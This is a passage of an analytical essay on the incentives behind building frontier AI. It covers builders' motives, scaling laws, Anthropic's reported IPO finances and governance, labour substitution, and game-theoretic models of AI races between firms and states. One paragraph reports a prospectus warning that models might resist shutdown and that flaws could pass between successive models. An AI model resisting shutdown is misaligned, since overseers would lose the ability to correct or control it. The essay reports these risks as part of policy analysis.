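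Häggström gives an overlapping list of reasons, including the thought that someone else will build such systems anyway, each company's belief that it is the safest one to build them, and a macho confidence that "we can handle it". He insists that explaining why people build these systems does not excuse building them.

Amodei gives a different account of himself. He writes that he was haunted by the question of whether to work in the field at all, and that he answered it by concluding that careful builders could lower the risk for everyone. They would develop safeguards and show that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers would push other companies to do the same. If he is right, the comparison with a bridge is misleading, because the engineer can prevent the bridge by refusing to build it, while Amodei believes several others will build these systems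 whatever he does. His justification depends on that belief, and it would fail if all the builders could agree to stop. But his account shows that people who keep working on these systems have not necessarily failed to imagine the danger or take it seriously.

The psychological explanation is also difficult to refute, because it fits opposite reactions. An executive's calm can be taken as evidence that he does not really believe in the danger, and anguish in one who keeps building as evidence of how strong the incentives are. Selection affects the critics too, because people who expect disaster are the least likely to join a company where they might learn that a problem is easier than they thought. Even a complete explanation of why someone holds a belief does not settle whether it is true. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Newton, who ruined his health with alchemy, but he was also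 right about gravity.

People's actions when their reasons change are better evidence of their motives than how they sound. Hinton stopped quoting Oppenheimer and left Google to speak freely about the risks, although he was 75 and had already made most of his discoveries. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could test that promise if the company said in advance what evidence would persuade it.

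## The economic incentive

A researcher can study intelligence on a small budget, but training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and whoever provides the money expects a return. Developers seek that return partly by making existing models cheaper and selling them more widely, but they also put enormous sums into building more capable ones.

### Why a slightly better system can be worth much more

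Suppose an agent has to do a ten-step job in which any mistake spoils the result. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). At 99% per step, it completes the job about 90% of the time. For a 100-step job, the same improvement raises the completion rate from 0.6% to 37%. A gain of four percentage points would look modest on a test of single steps, but it largely determines whether the agent can do long jobs.

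Suppose a firm pays a person $100 to do a job of thirty steps. Each attempt by an agent costs $5 in computing and $15 for someone to check the result, and if the check finds a mistake, the person does the job instead. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes 21% of these jobs, so the average cost is $20 plus 79% of $100, or about $99, which saves the firm almost nothing. If the developer made this agent free to run, the firm would save only another $5. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 74% of the jobs and brings the average cost down to $46. The developer can charge the firm a good part of that saving.

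The example assumes that every step is equally risky and that the checker catches every failure. Real agents correct some of their own mistakes, and their failures cluster in the hard parts of a job. Even so, Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of work fitted early measurements of agents fairly well. A low price can also make up for a model's weakness when a computer checks the work, since a firm can run a poor model fifty times and keep the one success. Capability is worth most when a person has to check the work, though the cost of each check also gives firms a reason to skip it.

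The price of a given level of AI capability also falls quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A developer that stopped improving its models would soon be selling something that many others sold for almost nothing. Customers also seem to notice which model is best. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth last summer largely to disappointing models while OpenAI had an impressive one, though he mentions seasonal effects as another possible cause.

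### How scaling laws made capability something to invest in

A large market does not help a company that has no idea how to reach it. Before 2020, nobody could say with much confidence what a language model would gain from ten times as much computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, supplied an answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and found that it fell along smooth curves as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the computing power. With computing power *C* spent in the way they judged best, loss was proportional to

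*C*^(−0.05).

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by about 29%. The returns diminish steeply, but they were dependable over a vast range. Four of the paper's ten authors, including Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, corrected the advice on how to spend the money. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

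*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable settings in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. No amount of spending removes the 1.69. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion settings and had trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Almost all of the avoidable loss came from too little text. Their new model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion settings but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. It used about the same computing power as Gopher and did better across a wide range of tests. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later found that the published constants fit the paper's own data poorly, although their corrected version supports much the same advice.

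With such a formula, a company can train a series of small models, draw the curve and estimate how well a far larger one will perform before paying for it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. A developer could now ask for money to buy a specific number of chips and say how much improvement it expected in return. Investors in a new drug have no comparable forecast, because a drug that works in mice may do nothing in people.

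The formula predicts loss, but customers pay for abilities, and OpenAI said in the same report that some of these remained hard to predict. Developers have since found other ways to turn computing power into capability. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it reported that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason about each question. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how reinforcement learning scales. They could predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones, but the gains followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off at a height that depended on the training method. Spending more money on a poor method therefore brings less improvement than the early papers might suggest.

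In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the scaling laws have over a decade of evidence behind them, and that if they hold for another year or two, they will probably produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. The first claim, about the past, is broadly fair. The second assumes that lower loss and higher test scores will keep turning into useful work, which investors have to take on trust.

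### Revenue, spending and the listing of November 2026

Anthropic's accounts are now the best public evidence of how much people pay for capability, because the company had to publish them before it could sell shares on the stock market. OpenAI has not gone public, so its revenue figures tend to come from its executives or unnamed sources.

Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023. The table gives the later figures from its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express) and, for the third quarter, in *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (The Business Times). The 2026 figures are probably unaudited, because auditors normally examine only full-year accounts.

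| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |

The company also reported a loss before tax of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. The filing attributes most of this to accounting charges, whereas Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* attributes it largely to the cost of computing. The charges arose because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed on them rose as the company became more valuable. The operating loss is a better guide to the business.

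By 31 October the annualised run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, had reached $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month earlier. Growth has slowed, with revenue more than doubling between the first and second quarters and then rising 47% in the third. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year before. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

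The Business Times reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, and has committed to spending nearly $900 billion more. The contracts include at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Other published totals are lower. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites $475 billion over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Other companies do much of the building and borrow heavily for it, so the capital spending appears in their accounts, and Anthropic's promised payments help justify it.

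Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. When the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering totalled 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), the first day's closing price of $97.17 valued the company at $1.75 trillion including shares still due to employees and others, or $1.27 trillion without them. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

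The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that a further $26 billion came from a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven sell chips or computing services, so they gain when Anthropic spends money. This makes their investment weaker evidence of Anthropic's worth than the same sum from a pension fund.

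### What the prospectus told investors about safety and profit

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The prospectus also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is a strange warning to find in a document offering shares for sale, but it is weak evidence of what the directors privately believe, because companies list every danger they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

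CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models might resist being shut down. Anthropic uses its own models to help build their successors. It says that flaws could pass from one model to the next, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. Yet Mowshowitz reads this process, carried through to recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. On his reading, the company says that it will lose to its rivals without it and that it will not slow down alone. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that investors were being asked to fund a race in which capability could outpace safety.

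A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, is supposed to protect Anthropic's purpose. The prospectus says that the trust elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the trust chooses three of the seven directors outright and the shareholders choose another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to consent. The founders also hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes. If they disagreed with the trust about whether to release a profitable model, the trust might not be able to replace enough directors to stop them.

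Outside shareholders have even less power, so they cannot simply vote for more profit and less caution. But the company still faces financial pressure. Its share price affects the wealth of the many employees who hold shares and its ability to raise the capital it will need. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, though they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also points to the filing's disclosure that customers pay according to use and can cut back, while many computing costs are fixed. A company in that position can pause a release in a good year, but in a bad year it might have to choose between pausing and paying its debts.

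According to the prospectus, a safety failure would also be expensive. This gives investors some reason to pay for precautions, but only against harm that would cost the company money. According to Business Today, Altman said that OpenAI had delayed its own listing to deal with safety concerns. If so, financial incentives do not always outweigh safety concerns, but a company gives up much less by postponing a share sale than by halting research.

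### Replacing people and helping them

The largest possible market for a more capable system is the work that people do now. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that this is why companies want AGI in particular. Tools short of AGI could make workers more productive, but AGI could replace them one for one, and wages make up a substantial share of the roughly $100 trillion world economy. He thinks companies will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker but much less for a tool. Anthropic's sales are some evidence against this, because thousands of firms already pay large sums for systems that cannot replace most of their employees. But the company's valuation would be hard to justify if it could only ever sell tools.

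The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that companies have too much incentive to replace workers and too little to extend workers' abilities. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built robots to do every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had far more leisure, but still no antibiotics or aeroplanes, because most later progress came from doing things that nobody could do before. Yet scientists treat matching human abilities as a natural goal, and managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to reorganise a department around new abilities. This becomes a trap because workers who can be replaced lose bargaining power, and with it the means to demand a different arrangement.

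Taxes also encourage employers to replace workers with machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5% and recent investment in software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a woman would do a job for no less than $60,000 after tax. At a 25% tax rate, she costs her employer $80,000. A machine that does the same work uses $70,000 of resources and, with a 5% tax, costs about $73,700. The employer saves $6,300 by replacing her, although the machine uses $10,000 more than she would have needed to be paid, and taxpayers cover the difference.

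Daron Acemoglu has long argued that the direction of technology is partly a choice, and that prices, taxes and researchers' ambitions influence that choice. It can be hard to tell technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them. A system that lets one programmer do the work of three helps her, but it may replace two of her colleagues unless customers want three times as much software.

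Defenders of replacement reply that customers may want much more once the price falls. Cheaper legal advice would reach people who now go without, and customers who save money can spend it on other things that people make. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, but people found other work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2022) found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that had not existed in 1940. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo accept that lower prices can create work in this way, but point out that the effect is weakest for what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers and hardly lower the price.

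That is an argument for greater capability, since an excellent machine lowers prices more than a mediocre one. But the farm worker could move to a factory because the tractor could not do factory work. Amodei writes that AI may be a more general substitute for human thinking than any earlier technology, and that serious and lasting job losses are a decent possibility. He says Anthropic encourages customers to find new sources of revenue instead of only cutting costs. The economist Raghuram Rajan explains in a Mint column that this may be difficult because replacing existing jobs brings in revenue sooner than redesigning them, and developers with huge computing bills need revenue soon.

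### Whether customers are getting their money's worth

Sales show only that customers expect to benefit. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Bain, a consulting firm, had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Altman called companies' worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. Torsten Slok of Apollo, an investment firm, goes further, and is quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) as saying that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry.

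These findings weaken the argument that demand alone justifies the spending. The systems could still be useful, because profits are a poor measure of usefulness. If every bank cuts its costs by the same amount and competition forces them all to pass on the savings, customers receive the whole benefit and bank profits do not change. Some of the gain may also go to employees who finish their work early without telling their employer. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots. The chatbots saved their users about 3% of their time on average but had no detectable effect on their pay or recorded hours. The study covers 2023 and 2024, when the systems were much weaker.

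Gains can also disappear before they reach a finished product. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments with 4,867 programmers at three companies and found that access to an AI assistant increased completed tasks by about 26%. But the study counted changes to programs rather than working programs delivered to customers. If writing code takes a third of the time needed to release a product, writing it twice as fast saves only a sixth of the total. Design, testing and approval take as long as before, or longer if there is more code to review.

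Rajan asks why developers spend so much on better models when so few customers can make full use of the ones they have. He observes that a model may be able to do new mathematics, while his own bank has yet to produce a chatbot that can sort out a transfer. He suggests several motives besides current demand, including the thrill of the work and the belief that the first company to build a self-improving system will stay ahead for good. His bank could probably get a much better chatbot from the models already on sale if it reorganised its systems around them. Similarly, factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings first.

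But a product that is little used may still be worth improving. A bank may leave a model idle because it makes one mistake in every thirty transfers, and would buy a more reliable one immediately. If the obstacle is old software or unclear responsibility, a more capable model helps less, unless it can also do the reorganising. Developers are in effect betting that unreliability is the more common obstacle. That is plausible for work such as programming, where the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps in a job, but less so for a bank whose departments do not share their records.

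### Demand and expectation

Demand cannot explain how the pursuit of more capable systems began. Anthropic had only $41 million of revenue in 2023, and by then investors had already paid for years of research, mostly because of performance trends and hope. In the third quarter of 2026, however, customers were paying nearly enough for Anthropic's existing models to support the company at its size at the time. Its revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs, which normally include research as well as the cost of serving customers.

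Customers were not paying Anthropic enough to support its plans. Business Today reports that more than $70 billion of the company's computing commitments fall due within twelve months, which would take most of its October run rate before salaries. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times that run rate. For an investor buying at that price to earn 10% a year from steady profits, Anthropic would need to make an annual profit of $175 billion, more than twice its annualised revenue in October. Annualised revenue might reach $175 billion within ten months if it kept rising by $10 billion a month, but a profit of that size is much harder to reach. The Korea Times reports that investors increasingly doubt that returns will ever justify the industry's spending.

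Investors' expectations have therefore run ahead of demand, though demand is real and growing fast. These expectations also push companies to build more capable systems. Once a company has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, it needs to sell far more capability than it does now, so it will look for ways to provide it. If investors lost confidence, Anthropic could probably keep selling its present models, but it would struggle to pay for much larger ones. Rajan expects something similar if governments restrict new data centres. With less computing power available, investors would put more of it into serving customers and less into developing new models.

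## Competition between companies and between states

A frontier developer with large bills to pay also has to watch its rivals, because it can lose customers to a better model. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this remark to introduce a study of why rivals find it so hard to stop. Competition becomes a race when each party's reward depends on being ahead of the others, so a party that takes extra time to be careful loses ground. People in a race can all prefer caution and still rush, depending on how much they want to win and how dangerous they think rushing is.

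### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two equally able developers are trying to build the same powerful system, and each can either take care or rush. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Here *e* measures how much a developer minds losing. If both take care, there is no catastrophe and each wins half the time. If only one rushes, it always wins but causes a catastrophe with probability *r*. If both rush, each wins half the time and the probability of catastrophe is still *r*. The table gives one developer's average payoff.

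| | Both take care | It rushes alone | Both rush | Only the rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In general | 1 − *e*/2 | 1 − *r* | (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*/2) | (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*) |
| *e* = 0.6, *r* = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| *e* = 0.6, *r* = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Rushing against a careful rival is worthwhile only if 1 − *r* is greater than 1 − *e*/2, that is, if *r* is less than *e*/2. If *e* is 0.6, *r* has to be below 0.3.

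At a risk of 10%, a developer does better by rushing, whether or not its rival does. It gets 0.9 instead of 0.7 if the rival takes care, and 0.63 instead of 0.36 if the rival rushes. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both rush and get 0.63, although each could have had 0.7 if both had taken care.

At a risk of 40%, rushing against a careful rival has a payoff of only 0.6, so two developers who trust each other to be careful have no reason to rush. But if one rushes, the other does better to rush too, so mutual caution and mutual rushing are both stable. A developer does better to rush if it thinks its rival has more than about a 36% chance of rushing.

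The size of the risk does not affect a developer's choice when its rival is already rushing, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe, 1 − *r*, multiplies the payoff of both its options. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same result in a model of two powers competing to build AGI. The result assumes that a second developer adds no risk by rushing too. If it raised the risk from 40% to more than 66%, a careful developer would do better to let its rival win.

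In either case, both developers would rather both take care than both rush, so what Hassabis and Amodei said doesn't show which game they are in. What a company did after its rivals had demonstrably stopped would be more informative.

The developers may also disagree about the danger, and one confident developer can lead others to rush even if they think it is a terrible gamble. If one thinks the risk is 10% and the other thinks it is 40%, the optimist will rush in any case, and the pessimist, knowing this, will rush as well.

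### How teams, enmity and information affect the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c* drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Instead of choosing only between taking care and rushing, each team picks a safety level *s* anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the system first, and either succeeds, with probability *s*, or causes a disaster. The payoffs are the same as in the example above. If µ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, but if µ is small, a team can gain a great deal by taking fewer precautions.

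They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/µ. Winning is better than losing by *e*, but only if the system is safe, so the expected gain is δ*se*/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is δ/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

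*s* = µ / (*en*),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

The next table applies their formulas with µ at 2.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger or leaves it at zero. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

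More surprisingly, complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that has no idea where it stands has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is weak. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, because the runner-up then no longer gains by cutting its own safety to get past. If the lead is narrow, the leader takes large risks to keep it. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

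In all these equilibria, the teams accept a risk of disaster by cutting corners, but the most capable team still wins, as it would have if none had done so.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, merging teams, and directing research towards methods that give careless teams little advantage. Their model leaves out customers, who may avoid a product that misbehaves. It also ends when the first system is built, whereas AI companies have so far competed over many releases, and a company that falls behind can recover within months. Finally, the model assumes that every team knows how much danger it is adding, but one team may cut a precaution because it is desperate and another because it thinks the precaution is useless.

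### When companies race for something they do not want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by a University of Chicago team of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models the same problem for companies with limited resources. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms split the same total resources, a larger fraction goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

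They also find a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they keep racing even though achieving it has negative expected value. The two-developer example produces the same behavior if each developer values a world without the new system at 0.5 and *r* is 0.4. If both rush, each gets 0.42, so both would prefer that nobody built the system. But a developer that holds back alone gets only 0.24. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would also affect firms that had stayed out, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

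A company can therefore sincerely warn about AI and still build it, and can ask for rules because it would rather compete under them. It might also ask for rules to burden smaller rivals, and the model does not distinguish between these two motives.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources may reduce the risk because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed. Restricting computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can all help in some circumstances.

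In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds companies up. He models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule required all three to devote the same share of their computing power to research, and that share were chosen to serve their joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

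These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that his companies would put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore cannot show that real companies race this hard, only what would have to be true if they did. At that pace, a month's delay would reduce the total hazard (the rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to the harm done to other companies would together justify giving up a reduction of less than a tenth of that size, so the desire to beat the others has to account for the rest.

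Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. For the same reason, an agreement to audit safety that leaves companies free to choose their speed would not slow them in his model. Sharing all discoveries immediately would slow them, because nobody could get ahead. But real companies keep secrets, and what they publish also reaches competitors abroad who may not share their own discoveries. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to learn how to make systems safer. If they learn nothing, they may spend longer exposed to a dangerous system.

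### Whether rivals can stop together

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would wipe out both, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% and carries a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues. If the chance is 4%, it would rather stop, provided the other firm stops too.

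If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they do not race forever. A firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and then have no good reason to continue alone. If detection is slow, a firm that stops first loses ground without ending the danger, so there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection removes these equilibria under fairly general conditions, but each firm still prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Both therefore go too far, by an amount roughly proportional to the delay in detection.

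The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each thinks its rival is probably the type that will never stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop or race to disaster. Faster detection can even make things worse for a time, because each firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops first.

This is consistent with the result that information makes races more dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues study what happens when teams know how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms know whether their rivals have stopped. AI companies constantly publish test scores, so everyone can see how close the others are. It is much harder to see whether a competitor has cut its safety testing or is still training the model it promised to pause.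 If both accounts are right, the industry has plenty of the information that encourages racing but little of the kind that would help it stop.

Competition can delay deployment as well as hasten it. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that firms may deploy too early when being first brings an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. Experimental evidence is limited, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on what their opponents did, who was ahead and how the first round had gone. The analysis was exploratory, and the race was short and put only the player's own rewards at risk, but it still suggests that a company in second place may pose more of a risk than the leader.

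### The German bomb

Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build one, but the Allies did not know this and worked for two more years as if the race were close.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned otherwise. He recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, that General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since Soviet soldiers were dying by the thousand in the war against Germany. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

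Nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place that July. Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had not left. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how their work would be used.

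Rotblat gave his account from memory after forty years, and he reports the meaning of Groves's remark without vouching for the exact words. The war with Japan was also a serious reason to continue, so the project did not continue merely out of habit. Still, the case is hard to fit into a model in which the rival is the only reason to hurry. Fear of a competitor started the project, but by the time that fear had gone, the people working on it had other reasons to finish. Rotblat's departure could have little influence on them, because an intelligence officer insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving.

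### Laboratories founded to answer other laboratories

OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first.

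Anthropic was founded partly in response to OpenAI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that its founders were researchers who had left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's restraint can have delayed such chatbots by only a few months, roughly as Gan's model predicts.

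Each founder may have been right that a more careful company was better than leaving the field to the existing ones, but each new company also added a competitor. In the table for *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams with enmity of 1 and no information run no risk, and adding a third team raises the risk to 33%. That figure depends on the newcomer behaving like the others, which the founders of such companies deny they will do. A cautious entrant can reduce the danger in the Chicago model, but that entrant is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. To have the same effect, a private company with investors to satisfy would have to stay more careful than its rivals even when it loses customers as a result, or persuade those rivals to copy it.

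Some AI companies' safety policies have let them change their own safeguards if rivals are less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly said that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

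A developer whose rival is already rushing may reason that the danger will exist anyway, so being cautious would cause it to fall behind without adding much safety. This is sometimes true. Withholding a model that could help criminals, for example, protects nobody if they can use an equally capable one from elsewhere. The argument is much less convincing for loss of control, because each additional poorly controlled system is another chance for something to go wrong.

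Companies can also abuse such clauses, because the company that wants to relax its standards is the one that judges whether a rival has relaxed first. If two companies have such clauses and each suspects the other, both can lower their standards in small steps and describe every step as a response. The clauses would be safer if an outsider decided when the condition had been met. Both clauses do require the company to announce what it has done, so rivals and governments would at least find out. OpenAI's charter instead made a rival's progress a reason to help that rival, but OpenAI could always decide that no rival was careful enough to qualify.

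### The United States and China

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers. The companies are competing for customers, but people disagree about what the superpowers are competing for.

The argument for a national race combines three predictions: AGI will come soon, it will come suddenly, and the country that gets it first will gain a lasting advantage over all others. Transformer finds that these predictions were influential in the Biden administration. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum essay that disputes the usual reading of the race, quotes him dismissing an international safety treaty as fanciful. He thought that governments that took AI seriously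 enough to worry about safety would also see how much they could gain by being ahead.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) documents how American politicians of both parties talk about a race. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan made dominance its main goal. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. In the two-developer example, a government that believes losing would be as bad as a catastrophe has an *e* of 1, and should rush against a careful rival at any risk below 50%.

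Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The Transformer article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, argues that American companies have spread the story because it is useful to them. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill to require safety tests said it would let China take the lead. Companies have cited the rivalry with China to argue both for and against export controls on chips.

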